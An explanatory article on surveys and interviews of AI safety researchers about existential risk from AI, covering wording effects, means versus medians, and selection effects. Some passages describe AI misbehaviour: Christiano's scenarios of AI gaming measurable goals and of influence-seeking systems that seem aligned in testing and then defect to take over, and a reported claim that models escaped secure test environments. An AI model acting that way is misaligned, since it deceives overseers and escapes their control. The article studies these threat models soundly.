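# Surveys and interviews of AI safety researchers on existential risk

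## What the studies ask, and whom they ask

Surveys and interviews of AI safety researchers collect specialists' estimates of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, and their views on what form it would take. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the potential value of humanity's future. Safety researchers work to make advanced AI safe, through either technical research or the study of governance and strategy. The studies are few and small. The best known are a 2020 questionnaire by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett and a 2021 questionnaire by Rob Bensinger. Writers usually cite them alongside 97 interviews that Vael Gates held in 2022, though Gates talked to machine-learning researchers in general.

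Numbers of this kind reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned with a public post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and worried about later systems that improve themselves. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Thairath Online in Thailand reported Hubinger's figure in *Anthropic Researcher Warns Over 10% Chance AI Could Exterminate All Humans* (2026).

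Reporters presented Hubinger's figure alongside others that sound similar but measure different things. Axios listed the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% for human extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Hinton's, as Axios gives it, has no time limit, and Amodei's phrase could include outcomes short of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, gave no number. He expects humans to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 poll of machine-learning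 researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical answer there was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about humans losing control. The second number is similar to Hubinger's, but the poll set no ten-year limit and most of its respondents were not safety researchers.

A questionnaire removes some of this muddle, because everyone answers an identically worded question. It also reaches people who would never post a number in public, which matters because observers disagree about whether public statements overstate or understate people's fears. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, quoted by PinkNews in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), suspected that some of the messaging was "PR and marketing" ahead of stock-market listings. Coxon claimed the reverse in a post that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*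 (2026), saying that executives and senior researchers tone down in the press what they fear in private. Bensinger published his respondents' answers without their names, and no listing was imminent in 2021, which weakens both suspicions about his data but doesn't rule them out.

### Wider than extinction

The field got its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. Survey researchers use the term more loosely, to mean the probability that such a catastrophe happens.

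Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that defining existential catastrophe as extinction leaves out outcomes about as bad, which a survey question about extinction alone would also miss. Nuclear war or a pandemic could reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation might never return. An oppressive regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. In both cases humanity survives but loses most of what its future might have held. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts the possibilities in much the same way, into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Bostrom also includes the case in which humanity survives but never reaches the technological level it could have reached.

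Much of a respondent's answer depends on whether a loss would be "permanent". Greaves points out that an observer just after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover could not know for certain whether the regime would last, or therefore how much of the future was lost. A respondent has to judge that in advance, along with how good the future would otherwise have been. Two people who predict exactly the same events may give different answers because they value those events differently.

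The wider definition also raises estimates. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 15% chance that AI takes permanent control while people live on in some diminished state. This researcher would answer 10% to a question about extinction and 25% to a question about existential catastrophe. Bensinger used the wider definition, asking about a future whose value is "drastically less than it could have been", so his results can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10%.

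### What a stated probability is

When a researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10%, the number is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly that person expects the event given what they know. An airline's accident rate can be calculated by counting flights and crashes, but nobody can calculate such a frequency for a catastrophe that has never happened and could happen only once. Bostrom ties the relevant sense of probability to the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. In his example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is unsafe for you to enter, even if it is in fact empty.

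Uncertainty alone can keep a risk estimate high, as Bostrom argues. An analysis might put the chance of some disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and the real chance of disaster in that case is 10%, then the overall chance is about one in a thousand (1% of 10%), almost all of it from the possible mistake. Similar reasoning may explain the round 10% that AI researchers often give, which Axios noted can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty.

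People can test their probability estimates for ordinary events by betting on them, or by checking over many forecasts whether the things they called 10% likely happened about a tenth of the time. Neither test works for existential risk. *Existential risks* (Bostrom, 2002) remarks that betting on human extinction would be foolish, because a winner could never collect. And if humanity is still flourishing in 2036, that will not refute somebody who put the risk at 10%, because they considered that outcome 90% likely.

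The journalist Amanda Shendruk concludes that the figures are worthless. A week after Hubinger's post, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". There is no agreed method for producing it, she argues, and a method would not help, because there is nothing to feed into it: weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and extinction by AI has neither. Pooling the hunches of many experts only turns many baseless numbers into one. She cites a forecasting exercise from 2022 with 169 participants, in which the answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%, and a large survey of AI researchers whose own authors warned that experts in a subject often forecast poorly. The number, on her account, borrows its authority from the reputation of whoever states it. (She also shortens Hubinger's decade to "by 2030", a slip that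 makes the claim more drastic than it was.)

This criticism is right that the figures do not measure the danger, and averaging them does not change that. But the answers are good data on what each specialist believes and how far specialists disagree. The spread from 0% to 75%, which Shendruk cites as proof that the figures are worthless, is itself a finding that nobody could have had without asking. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wanted to learn which dangers deserved more research and to show the full range of views. They treated the disagreement as their main result and did not present their findings as a forecast.

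The beliefs also matter because people choose jobs, make grants and resign over them, whether or not they are well founded. The lack of data is not a reason to give a low estimate either. Bostrom's point that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible applies to confident sceptics as much as to confident pessimists.

### Averages, and who is in the room

Published summaries of these surveys give a mean, a median or both, and the choice can change the headline figure. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 4%, 10%, 15% and 90%. The median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted, is 10%. The mean, the total divided by five, is 24%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the last researcher says 30% instead of 90%, the mean halves to 12% and the median stays at 10%.

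Extreme answers nearly always pull the mean upward, because most answers lie near the bottom of the scale. An answer can be ninety points above 10% but only ten points below it. In both questionnaires, the means were higher than the medians. The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks, but it hides extreme answers such as 90%, so the spread of answers needs reporting too.

Survey results are distorted when the people asked, or those who reply, differ from the group they represent. This is called a selection effect, and no choice of average corrects for it. Surveys of AI safety researchers are highly prone to it, since many people enter the field because they are already worried. In a hypothetical example, a thousand computer scientists read the arguments for AI risk. Nine hundred put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and a hundred put it at 20%. If one in a hundred of the first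 group and one in five of the second then go into safety work, the field gains 9 people who say 1% and 20 who say 20%. The median among these recruits is 20%, while the median among everyone who read the arguments is 1%.

Concern about existential risk also shaped the field's institutions. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe two of the oldest. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI and later to work on the dangers of building it. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with existential threats from AI among its main subjects. People who dismissed the danger had little reason to apply to either institute.

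Safety researchers may be worried because they have studied the question longest, or because people who were already worried chose the field. A survey of them alone cannot separate these explanations. The same problem arises inside companies. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that concern rose with seniority among employees. Senior people may know more, or the people who care most about the danger may stay longest.

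Of those invited, about 38% answered Bensinger's survey and 56% answered the survey by Clarke and colleagues. The estimates of risk could be too high if alarmed people are more willing to answer surveys about catastrophe, or too low if they are tired of such surveys. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, gave this as a reason for caution. He also wrote that respondents might have shaded their answers because they knew he thought the risk was high.

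### The three studies and their authors

In May 2021 Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to roughly 117 people and received 44 replies. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely this was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The second cause is close to what the field calls misalignment, when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. He invited people at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Open Philanthropy, and people who had recently left OpenAI. Respondents could mark themselves as technical researchers, as people who had done much governance or strategy work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work humans can do,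 though definitions vary across studies), or as both.

Nine months earlier, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had asked researchers a different question: if AI has caused an existential catastrophe, how likely is it that it happened in a particular way? They described several such ways, called scenarios or threat models. Their project grew out of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to the field try out research in teams, and a summer research fellowship at FHI. They wrote to 135 researchers at about a dozen organisations, plus some who worked independently, and 75 replied. Respondents gave conditional probabilities, which assume that a catastrophe has happened, so the survey contains no estimate of how likely one is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could still give a scenario a probability of 40%.

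Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who had finished a doctorate in computational cognitive science at Berkeley in 2021. The interviews were semi-structured, so Gates worked from a fixed list of questions but could follow up on the answers. Some questions were as broad as what the largest benefits and risks of AI might be. By June 2022, when Gates presented results in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), Gates had completed more than 70 interviews.

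The organisations that supplied respondents included MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. MIRI, which did mathematical research on alignment, decided in 2024 to prioritise public and political warnings about AI over research. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. CHAI, a research centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, was still operating in 2025. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of the field's research, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

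Two of the three studies surveyed or interviewed safety researchers. Gates's interviews, the third, are evidence about the wider profession that builds AI, and quoting them as the opinion of safety researchers misreads them. All three studies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When Clarke and colleagues sent out their questionnaire in August 2020, GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT's line descends from, was about two months old, and their respondents were judging systems that nobody had yet seen. By September 2026, Marks could cite models from several developers that had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to.

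## How likely is a catastrophe? The questionnaires

Bensinger ran his survey partly to check his 2017 prediction that most safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk above 10%. He had repeated the prediction in 2021, in an online argument about an analysis that gave low odds to some AI risk scenarios. He originally planned to ask technical researchers one question. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested including people who work on strategy, and Carl Shulman, who studies long-term risks, proposed the second question.

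### Too little research, or misaligned AI

Bensinger's two questions about a drastically less valuable future differ only in the cause, which is too little technical safety research in one (the research question) and AI systems not doing what their deployers intended in the other (the misalignment question).

Bensinger had to specify how much research would be enough. He asked respondents to imagine ten thousand top researchers, running as software copies of human minds, who work together on technical safety for 200 years of their own time, well before anyone builds AGI. The world is otherwise unchanged. The answer to the research question is the probability that our future will be drastically worse than that world's. Someone who thinks misaligned AI would probably ruin the future even after such an effort should give a low probability for the research question and a high one for the misalignment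 question.

Several people gave a lower figure for research than for misalignment. One gave 20% for research and 90% for misalignment, explaining that technical research is necessary but many other things also need a major effort. Another gave 26% and 66%, and listed ways in which more research might not help: the company that builds advanced AI might apply a solution badly or ignore it, safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to competitors, or alignment might be impossible. A few respondents gave a higher figure for research. One of them, who gave 73% and 70%, thought some AI dangers besides misalignment also have technical solutions.

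The median answer was 20% to the research question and 30% to the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Among the respondents who explained their answers, the least worried gave about 2% to both questions and the most worried gave 98% and 96%. The least worried respondent put the chance that humans achieve AGI at around 94%, so doubt about the technology does not explain the low answers.

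Some answers depended heavily on how people read the wording. One respondent answered 50% to the misalignment question, but noted that it could technically include futures in which nobody builds sufficiently advanced AI and said the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the question literally, because the people deploying an AI may themselves want something bad for the future. A third was unsure whether "drastically less" covered a wonderful future that could have been far better, and gave 20% as a compromise between the two readings.

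Bensinger set no threshold for "drastically". He later said he would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, whereas Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for the loss of most of it. A researcher who expects a future 80% as good as it could be should therefore answer yes under Bensinger's reading and no under Ord's. No respondent raised this, though some could have interpreted the word differently without noticing.

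Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organizations who responded, 11 did so, short of the 16 he needed. Among the 15 technical researchers, 10 did. Two more technical researchers, one at FHI and one at CHAI, answered exactly 10%, but counting them would have raised the total only to 13. Bensinger attributed the result partly to changes in the field since 2017, and accepted that it also cast doubt on his original claim.

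The sample is also less well defined than the figure of 117 invitations suggests. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, told people to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many of them fitted it. FHI's representative shared it broadly, including with some people who might not have qualified. The response rate of "about 38%" is therefore an estimate. The survey also represents some parts of the field much better than others. Nobody who replied named DeepMind as an employer, and 17 of the 44 named no employer at all.

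### The 2020 survey's broader question

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's August 2020 questionnaire asked how likely a catastrophe is, but their summary of it gave only conditional probabilities. One of the three posted the overall figures online in June 2021, in a discussion of Bensinger's results, and the blogger Scott Alexander reported the medians in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Seventy-five people answered the questionnaire, though some later write-ups give the sample as 135, which is the number invited.

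They used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe and counted one as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes catastrophes that AI causes directly and those that would not have happened without AI's involvement. It also includes futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

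Readers soon noticed that this definition includes even catastrophes that more advanced AI would have prevented. If a nuclear war destroyed civilisation in 2050, before anyone had built AGI, and an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, the catastrophe would count as due to AI because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to count them.

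A critic objected that nobody can act on a number that adds harm from too much AI to harm from too little, since the remedy might be to shut down AI research or to fund more of it. The authors answered that they wanted to know what researchers thought would go wrong, and had left the question of remedies to other surveys. That is a fair defence of the questionnaire, but the critic is right about the number, because readers can't tell from a 10% answer how much of that risk would disappear if AI development stopped.

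| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 44 replies | Drastic loss from too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| 2021, 44 replies | Drastic loss from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| 2020, 75 replies | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| 2020, 75 replies | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
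| 2020, 75 replies | The same, at any time, without further work by three communities | 25% | 32% |

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that individual estimates in the 2020 survey ran from 0.1% to 100%. Alexander took the median to mean that even people who work on aligning AI mostly give a "low" probability, about 10%, to unaligned AI causing human extinction. The question was broader than that and also covered war, misuse and futures in which nobody dies, so the median for extinction from unaligned AI alone should, if anything, be below 10%.

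Many respondents thought the danger was far away, judging by the 50-year figures. Going by the mean estimates, only about half of the total risk fell before 2070.

The last row of the table gives respondents' estimates assuming that AI safety and governance received no more money or work from people aligned with the overlapping ideas of effective altruism, longtermism and "rationality". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future should be a moral priority, and "rationality" here refers to an online community devoted to better reasoning. The mean estimate was nine percentage points higher under this assumption. Respondents evidently thought that this work would prevent a good deal of the risk, but many of them were doing it themselves and had obvious reasons to think well of its prospects.

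### Why the broader question got the lower answer

If an AI system ruins the future by doing something its deployers did not intend, humanity could presumably have avoided this by developing or governing AI differently. So nearly everything that counts under Bensinger's misalignment question should also count as a catastrophe due to AI. The 2020 question about such catastrophes also covers deliberate misuse and wars that AI makes worse, so its answers should be higher than those to Bensinger's question. They were much lower, with a median of 10% compared with Bensinger's 30%, and a mean of 23% compared with 40%.

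Chance probably explains only part of this gap. Suppose the answers in each survey had a standard deviation, a measure of their typical distance from the mean, of 25 percentage points. If both samples were drawn at random from one population, their means would typically differ by about five points, but they differed by 17. Neither sample was random, so the way the surveyors worded the questions and the people they reached are likelier explanations.

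One of the 2020 survey's authors suggested two ways the wording could have affected answers. Some people in that survey may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, which would lower their answers. And a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" may sound more likely than an existential catastrophe, even though both surveyors meant roughly the same thing. The respondent who answered 50% would have answered 15% on a narrower reading, so such an effect can be large for one person, but nobody knows how common it was.

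Only four organisations were on both invitation lists. Bensinger also approached OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 survey went to eight other organisations and to independent researchers. Bensinger thought this gave the 2020 sample fewer AI researchers and more people who worked mainly on subjects other than AGI. Respondents who named OpenAI as their employer averaged about 21% on the misalignment question, which lowered his mean, so their inclusion does not explain why it was higher than the 2020 survey's.

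MIRI staff may have raised the estimates in Bensinger's survey, since MIRI researchers were known for pessimism and Bensinger worked there. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Those five averaged 80% on the misalignment question.

Removing the five MIRI respondents lowers the mean only from about 40% to about 35%, which is still well above 23%. The 44 answers add up to roughly 1,765 percentage points. The five from MIRI account for 400 of these, leaving about 1,365 for the other 39 people.

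The 17 people who named no employer, whose answers averaged about 45%, may have included more MIRI staff. Excluding them and the five identified MIRI staff gives a mean of about 28% and a median of 26%. That mean is fairly close to the 2020 survey's 23%, but the median is still more than twice the 2020 figure. MIRI's presence can explain some of the gap between the means but little of the gap between the medians.

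Bensinger cautioned that people may have shaded their answers towards his, and this applies to respondents outside MIRI too. Some may also have followed the forum argument that prompted the survey, and the numbers they saw there could have affected their own. These influences would raise answers across the whole sample, and removing the MIRI staff would not correct for them. We can't measure them from the published answers.

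The answer formats differed too. Bensinger let people type any probability, while respondents to the 2020 survey chose from a list of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle one was 20%. Bensinger argued that so many fine gradations at the low end made low answers seem normal. He also had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see 65%, although he doubted that the order mattered much.

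The list had a sensible purpose, since people handle very small probabilities badly when they have to write them down unaided. But a respondent with only a vague sense that the risk is "moderate" could easily choose 10% or 15% from the list and type 30% into an empty box. This would shift answers in the middle of the range, where the median lies, and MIRI cannot explain that part of the gap. This explanation is still a guess, because neither survey tested it by randomly assigning the two formats to people from the same group.

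Bensinger's result is the more unusual of the two. Before he released it, a forum user who had collected earlier estimates of AI risk predicted a median of 6% and a mean of 14% for the research question. The actual figures were 20% and 30%, which ranked around fourth highest among the collection's fifteen or so estimates. Bensinger suspected that the earlier estimates were too low, because people who publicly call a risk small but worth attention sound like sober scientists, while those who call it likely sound like cranks.

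One respondent to the 2020 survey lends this some support, later remembering feeling odd about answering 65% when colleagues would probably say 10%. But that survey produced the lower figures even though its organisers had promised to keep individual answers confidential, so fear of looking foolish in public can't be the main reason the two questionnaires disagree.

### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs conferences for the effective altruism movement, surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security. The organisers described them as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, but not all of them do research. The Centre wrote in *Summit on Existential Security 2023* that it wanted an earlier summit to bring together people working directly on the problems and people working on "meta-level issues", which usually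 means jobs such as funding and recruitment.

The Centre published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to publication. They estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people said 70% or more.

These figures look similar to Bensinger's, but they cannot show whether opinion has changed since 2021. The summit question had a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it also covered every cause, which should raise them. One respondent placed most of the probability on side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. Permanent disempowerment is a further complication because, as some respondents pointed out, humans might lose control to successors who share their values, and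 the future could still go well. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and did not think this would necessarily make the future bad. Such an outcome might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

The Centre also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, at better quality and lower cost than human workers. The automation had to be feasible, but not necessarily adopted. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Several people said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work.

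People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak. At −0.25, it means that differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. They all answered months before forecasters brought their dates forward in the autumn of 2026, as the AI Futures Project did in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November. The 2033 median is therefore a poor guide to what the same people would say now. Their risk estimates may have risen too, but the weak correlation gives little basis for saying by how much.

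The survey drew criticism as soon as it appeared. One commenter described an echo chamber in which the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, poll them, and then announce that the field's leaders agree. He guessed that the invited circle accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who hold such views, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic believed. He said that attendees' own votes had decided which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, although he didn't have the full data.

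The dispute about memos matters more for the survey's questions on where to put money and effort than for its risk estimates, because the memos the critic singled out argued about priorities. The invitation list is the bigger problem for the estimates. Another critic named several groups that care about existential risk but think differently from the summit's core circle, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee judged that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. A further commenter noted that people who expect AGI to be far off, or who work on AI's present-day harms, would seldom attend such an event.

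The answers fit the complaint about invitations better than the complaint about an echo chamber. The 59 respondents disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. But none went below 5%, whereas the 2020 survey had answers as low as 0.1% and one of Bensinger's respondents answered 2%.

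## Which catastrophe? The scenario questionnaire

In the main question of the 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give the probability of each of five scenarios and of a sixth option for anything else.

The survey covered the five scenarios that had come up most in earlier discussions. By 2020 the field's original scenario, in which a single AI outgrows human control, had drawn much criticism. Researchers had proposed several alternatives, mostly in blog posts that were less detailed than a book and not peer reviewed, and it was no longer clear which of them specialists believed.

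### The five scenarios

The original story appears in the questionnaire as "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. In this scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little that people value. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives two reasons why AI might advance quickly from human level to far beyond it. Systems slightly better than people might speed up AI research, or a vastly more intelligent system might need only a few times as much computing power as a human-level one.

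Christiano doubted that failure would look like this. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) supplied two of the other scenarios. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about. An AI that has to reduce reported crime can suppress complaints, and one that has to raise profits can manipulate customers. People fix the early cases, but as the systems grow more complex, the fixes themselves require AI, which again pursues measurable goals. Humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future, perhaps without a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

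In Christiano's other scenario, many AI systems learn during training to seek influence. Developers keep the versions of a system that score well on some objective. A system that wants influence will also score well, because good performance gets it deployed and trusted, so developers can't use the scores to distinguish it from a system that wants what they want. Stricter tests may only favour systems that are better at seeming nice. The influence-seeking systems stay useful until a war, cyberattack or other shock, when a few of them stop cooperating, make the shock worse and trigger failures in the rest. Humans go extinct or permanently lose all their influence.

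In the remaining scenarios, people do the damage deliberately. One is a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without advances in AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) describes how AI could tempt a great power to attack by making a first strike more effective or by threatening to shift the balance of power. AI could also make a crisis escalate faster than humans can manage.

The misuse scenario covers other intentional harm. The survey referred respondents to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which Karnofsky worried that authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power could use AI to develop enormously powerful technologies. Misuse would include a dictatorship using AI to crush dissent forever, or terrorists ending civilisation with an AI-designed weapon.

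### Level averages and divided researchers

The five scenarios had similar medians (10% to 12.5%) and means (15% to 18%). "Other scenarios" had a higher median (20%) and mean (25%).

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5% because medians don't have to add up to 100%, even when each respondent's answers do. For example, if three respondents each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for each scenario is 10%, and the three medians add up to only 30%. The means are 33% each and do add up to 100%. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever most people give a scenario a low probability and a few give it a high one.

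This pattern also hides a lot of disagreement. In the survey, 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and about half gave at least two scenarios 5% or less. They did not all dismiss the same scenarios, since none had a very low median. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

Clarke and colleagues measured the spread by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the answers and their mean. Their benchmark for extreme disagreement was the spread that would result if respondents formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option. One group would put war at 100% and the other five would put it at 0%, for a mean of about 17%. The first group would be 83 points from the mean and the others 17 points, so the average distance would be (83 + 5 × 17) / 6, or about 28 points.

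The actual deviations ranged from 9 to 18 points, roughly a third to two-thirds of this benchmark. Complete agreement would give zero. For the superintelligence scenario, the deviation was 13 points and the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%, so even typical respondents could differ by a factor of four.

Respondents disagreed about how an existential catastrophe might happen, but few seem to have held their views firmly. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0, meaning they had picked answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as sure of their probabilities as they would be of the odds for a fair die.

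Scott Alexander was surprised that the averages were similar across scenarios. He had expected war and misuse to rank above the more futuristic scenarios, because people could use AI to destroy civilisation before anyone built the systems those scenarios require.

The "other scenarios" option covered everything the questionnaire had left out, so its high figure doesn't mean that researchers agreed on a sixth danger. Most of the possibilities they described in their comments had no public write-up, and at least a few were variations on the scenarios already listed. Readers of Christiano's essay had suggested further candidates in 2019, including AI-driven persuasion that leaves everybody effectively insane, and AI systems that permanently lock human values into a mistaken form.

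### How much was misalignment?

Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI: the single superintelligence, the influence-seeking systems and the easily measured goals. The median respondent gave these a combined probability of 50%. The three separate medians add up to at most 37.5% because respondents disagreed about the form misalignment would take, and many who doubted one scenario gave a higher probability to another. The true share may be slightly above half, because some of the "other" answers also described misalignment.

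In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that respondents might have done so because they came to think something else was more likely to happen first, not because they found the scenario far-fetched.

Conditional probabilities make this easy to misread. Suppose a researcher gives the superintelligence scenario a 5% chance and all other AI catastrophes together a 1% chance. Superintelligence then accounts for 83% of the risk. A few years later, after reading about influence-seeking systems and AI-driven war, the researcher raises the other catastrophes to 5% in total. Superintelligence now accounts for only 50% of the risk, although the researcher considers it exactly as likely as before. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the four years or so before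 the survey, so many respondents' estimates could have shifted in a similar way. Respondents were also reporting their earlier views from memory, which is imperfect.

### Problems with the list

The scenarios overlap, as the survey acknowledged. Its descriptions were meant to prevent double counting, for instance by excluding AI-driven wars from misuse. But Christiano had named a conflict between states as a likely trigger for the collapse in his influence-seeking scenario, so a respondent who expected that sequence could reasonably have chosen either war or influence-seeking. He also saw no clear line between his two scenarios.

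The label "Superintelligence" was also confusing, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios. The authors later thought it had probably been a mistake to name a single scenario after the book. But respondents had a written description of the scenario, which should have limited the confusion.

The choice of scenarios may have affected the averages. Someone with no opinion might split 100% evenly over the six options and give each about 17%, which is within the range of the five scenarios' means. Not all respondents did this, since most gave several scenarios very little. Still, if the questionnaire had merged the misalignment scenarios into one and split misuse into terrorism, dictatorship and rule by billionaires, misalignment might have received less than 50%. Nobody has tested this by giving different lists to similar groups.

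Respondents were also told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out snap judgements but introduced a selection effect, because people who spend time on an obscure scenario may be the ones who find it plausible. It also means the averages for different scenarios can come from different groups. When Bensinger asked whether belief in one scenario went with belief in another, Clarke reported only weak correlations and noted that the rule might have hidden stronger ones.

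Outsiders can't investigate most of this because the authors published only a summary. In June 2021 they offered to share a fuller version on request and said they might publish it later. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) still described the survey by quoting the summary, and the full paper does not seem to have appeared since. Alexander, who saw the fuller version in 2021, reported that people in governance leaned slightly towards war and misuse and technical researchers towards misalignment. He estimated the difference at something like 10% versus 15%, based on graphs that were hard to read.

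### From likelihoods to priorities

In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riché, tried to derive research priorities from the results. He matched each scenario with a field of work that might prevent it. He calculated that improving cooperation would be about half as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem, and that partial solutions to alignment would be as important as full ones.

Clarke doubted that the results could support such conclusions. The respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a single field of work could help against more than one scenario. For example, better cooperation might make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He thought it more useful to compare specific plans than whole fields.

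Riché replied that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort across several dangers, but that it doesn't justify ignoring the survey unless something more reliable exists. He saw little overlap between the misalignment scenarios and those involving war or misuse. He then asked whether the survey at least suggested that the main fields were within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

War and misuse together received between a quarter and a third of the probability in the survey, and the three misalignment scenarios about half, so the two groups are probably of the same order of magnitude. Anyone who considers one group ten times as important as the other needs reasons from outside the survey. The answers are too uncertain to support a distinction as fine as a factor of two. Funders also can't infer from a scenario's likelihood how much another year of work would reduce it.

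Researchers have not settled the question since. Takeover by unaligned AI was the most common scenario in the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), but some interviewees rejected its assumptions. In 2026 the Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem*, a joint project with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, was still collecting existing threat models. Its organisers say the field lacks a consolidated overview of these models, and hope eventually to bring researchers closer to consensus.

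### Where the 2026 summit wanted more effort

The February 2026 survey of 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security is the closest later evidence, although it did not cover likelihood. Respondents instead rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various dangers, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

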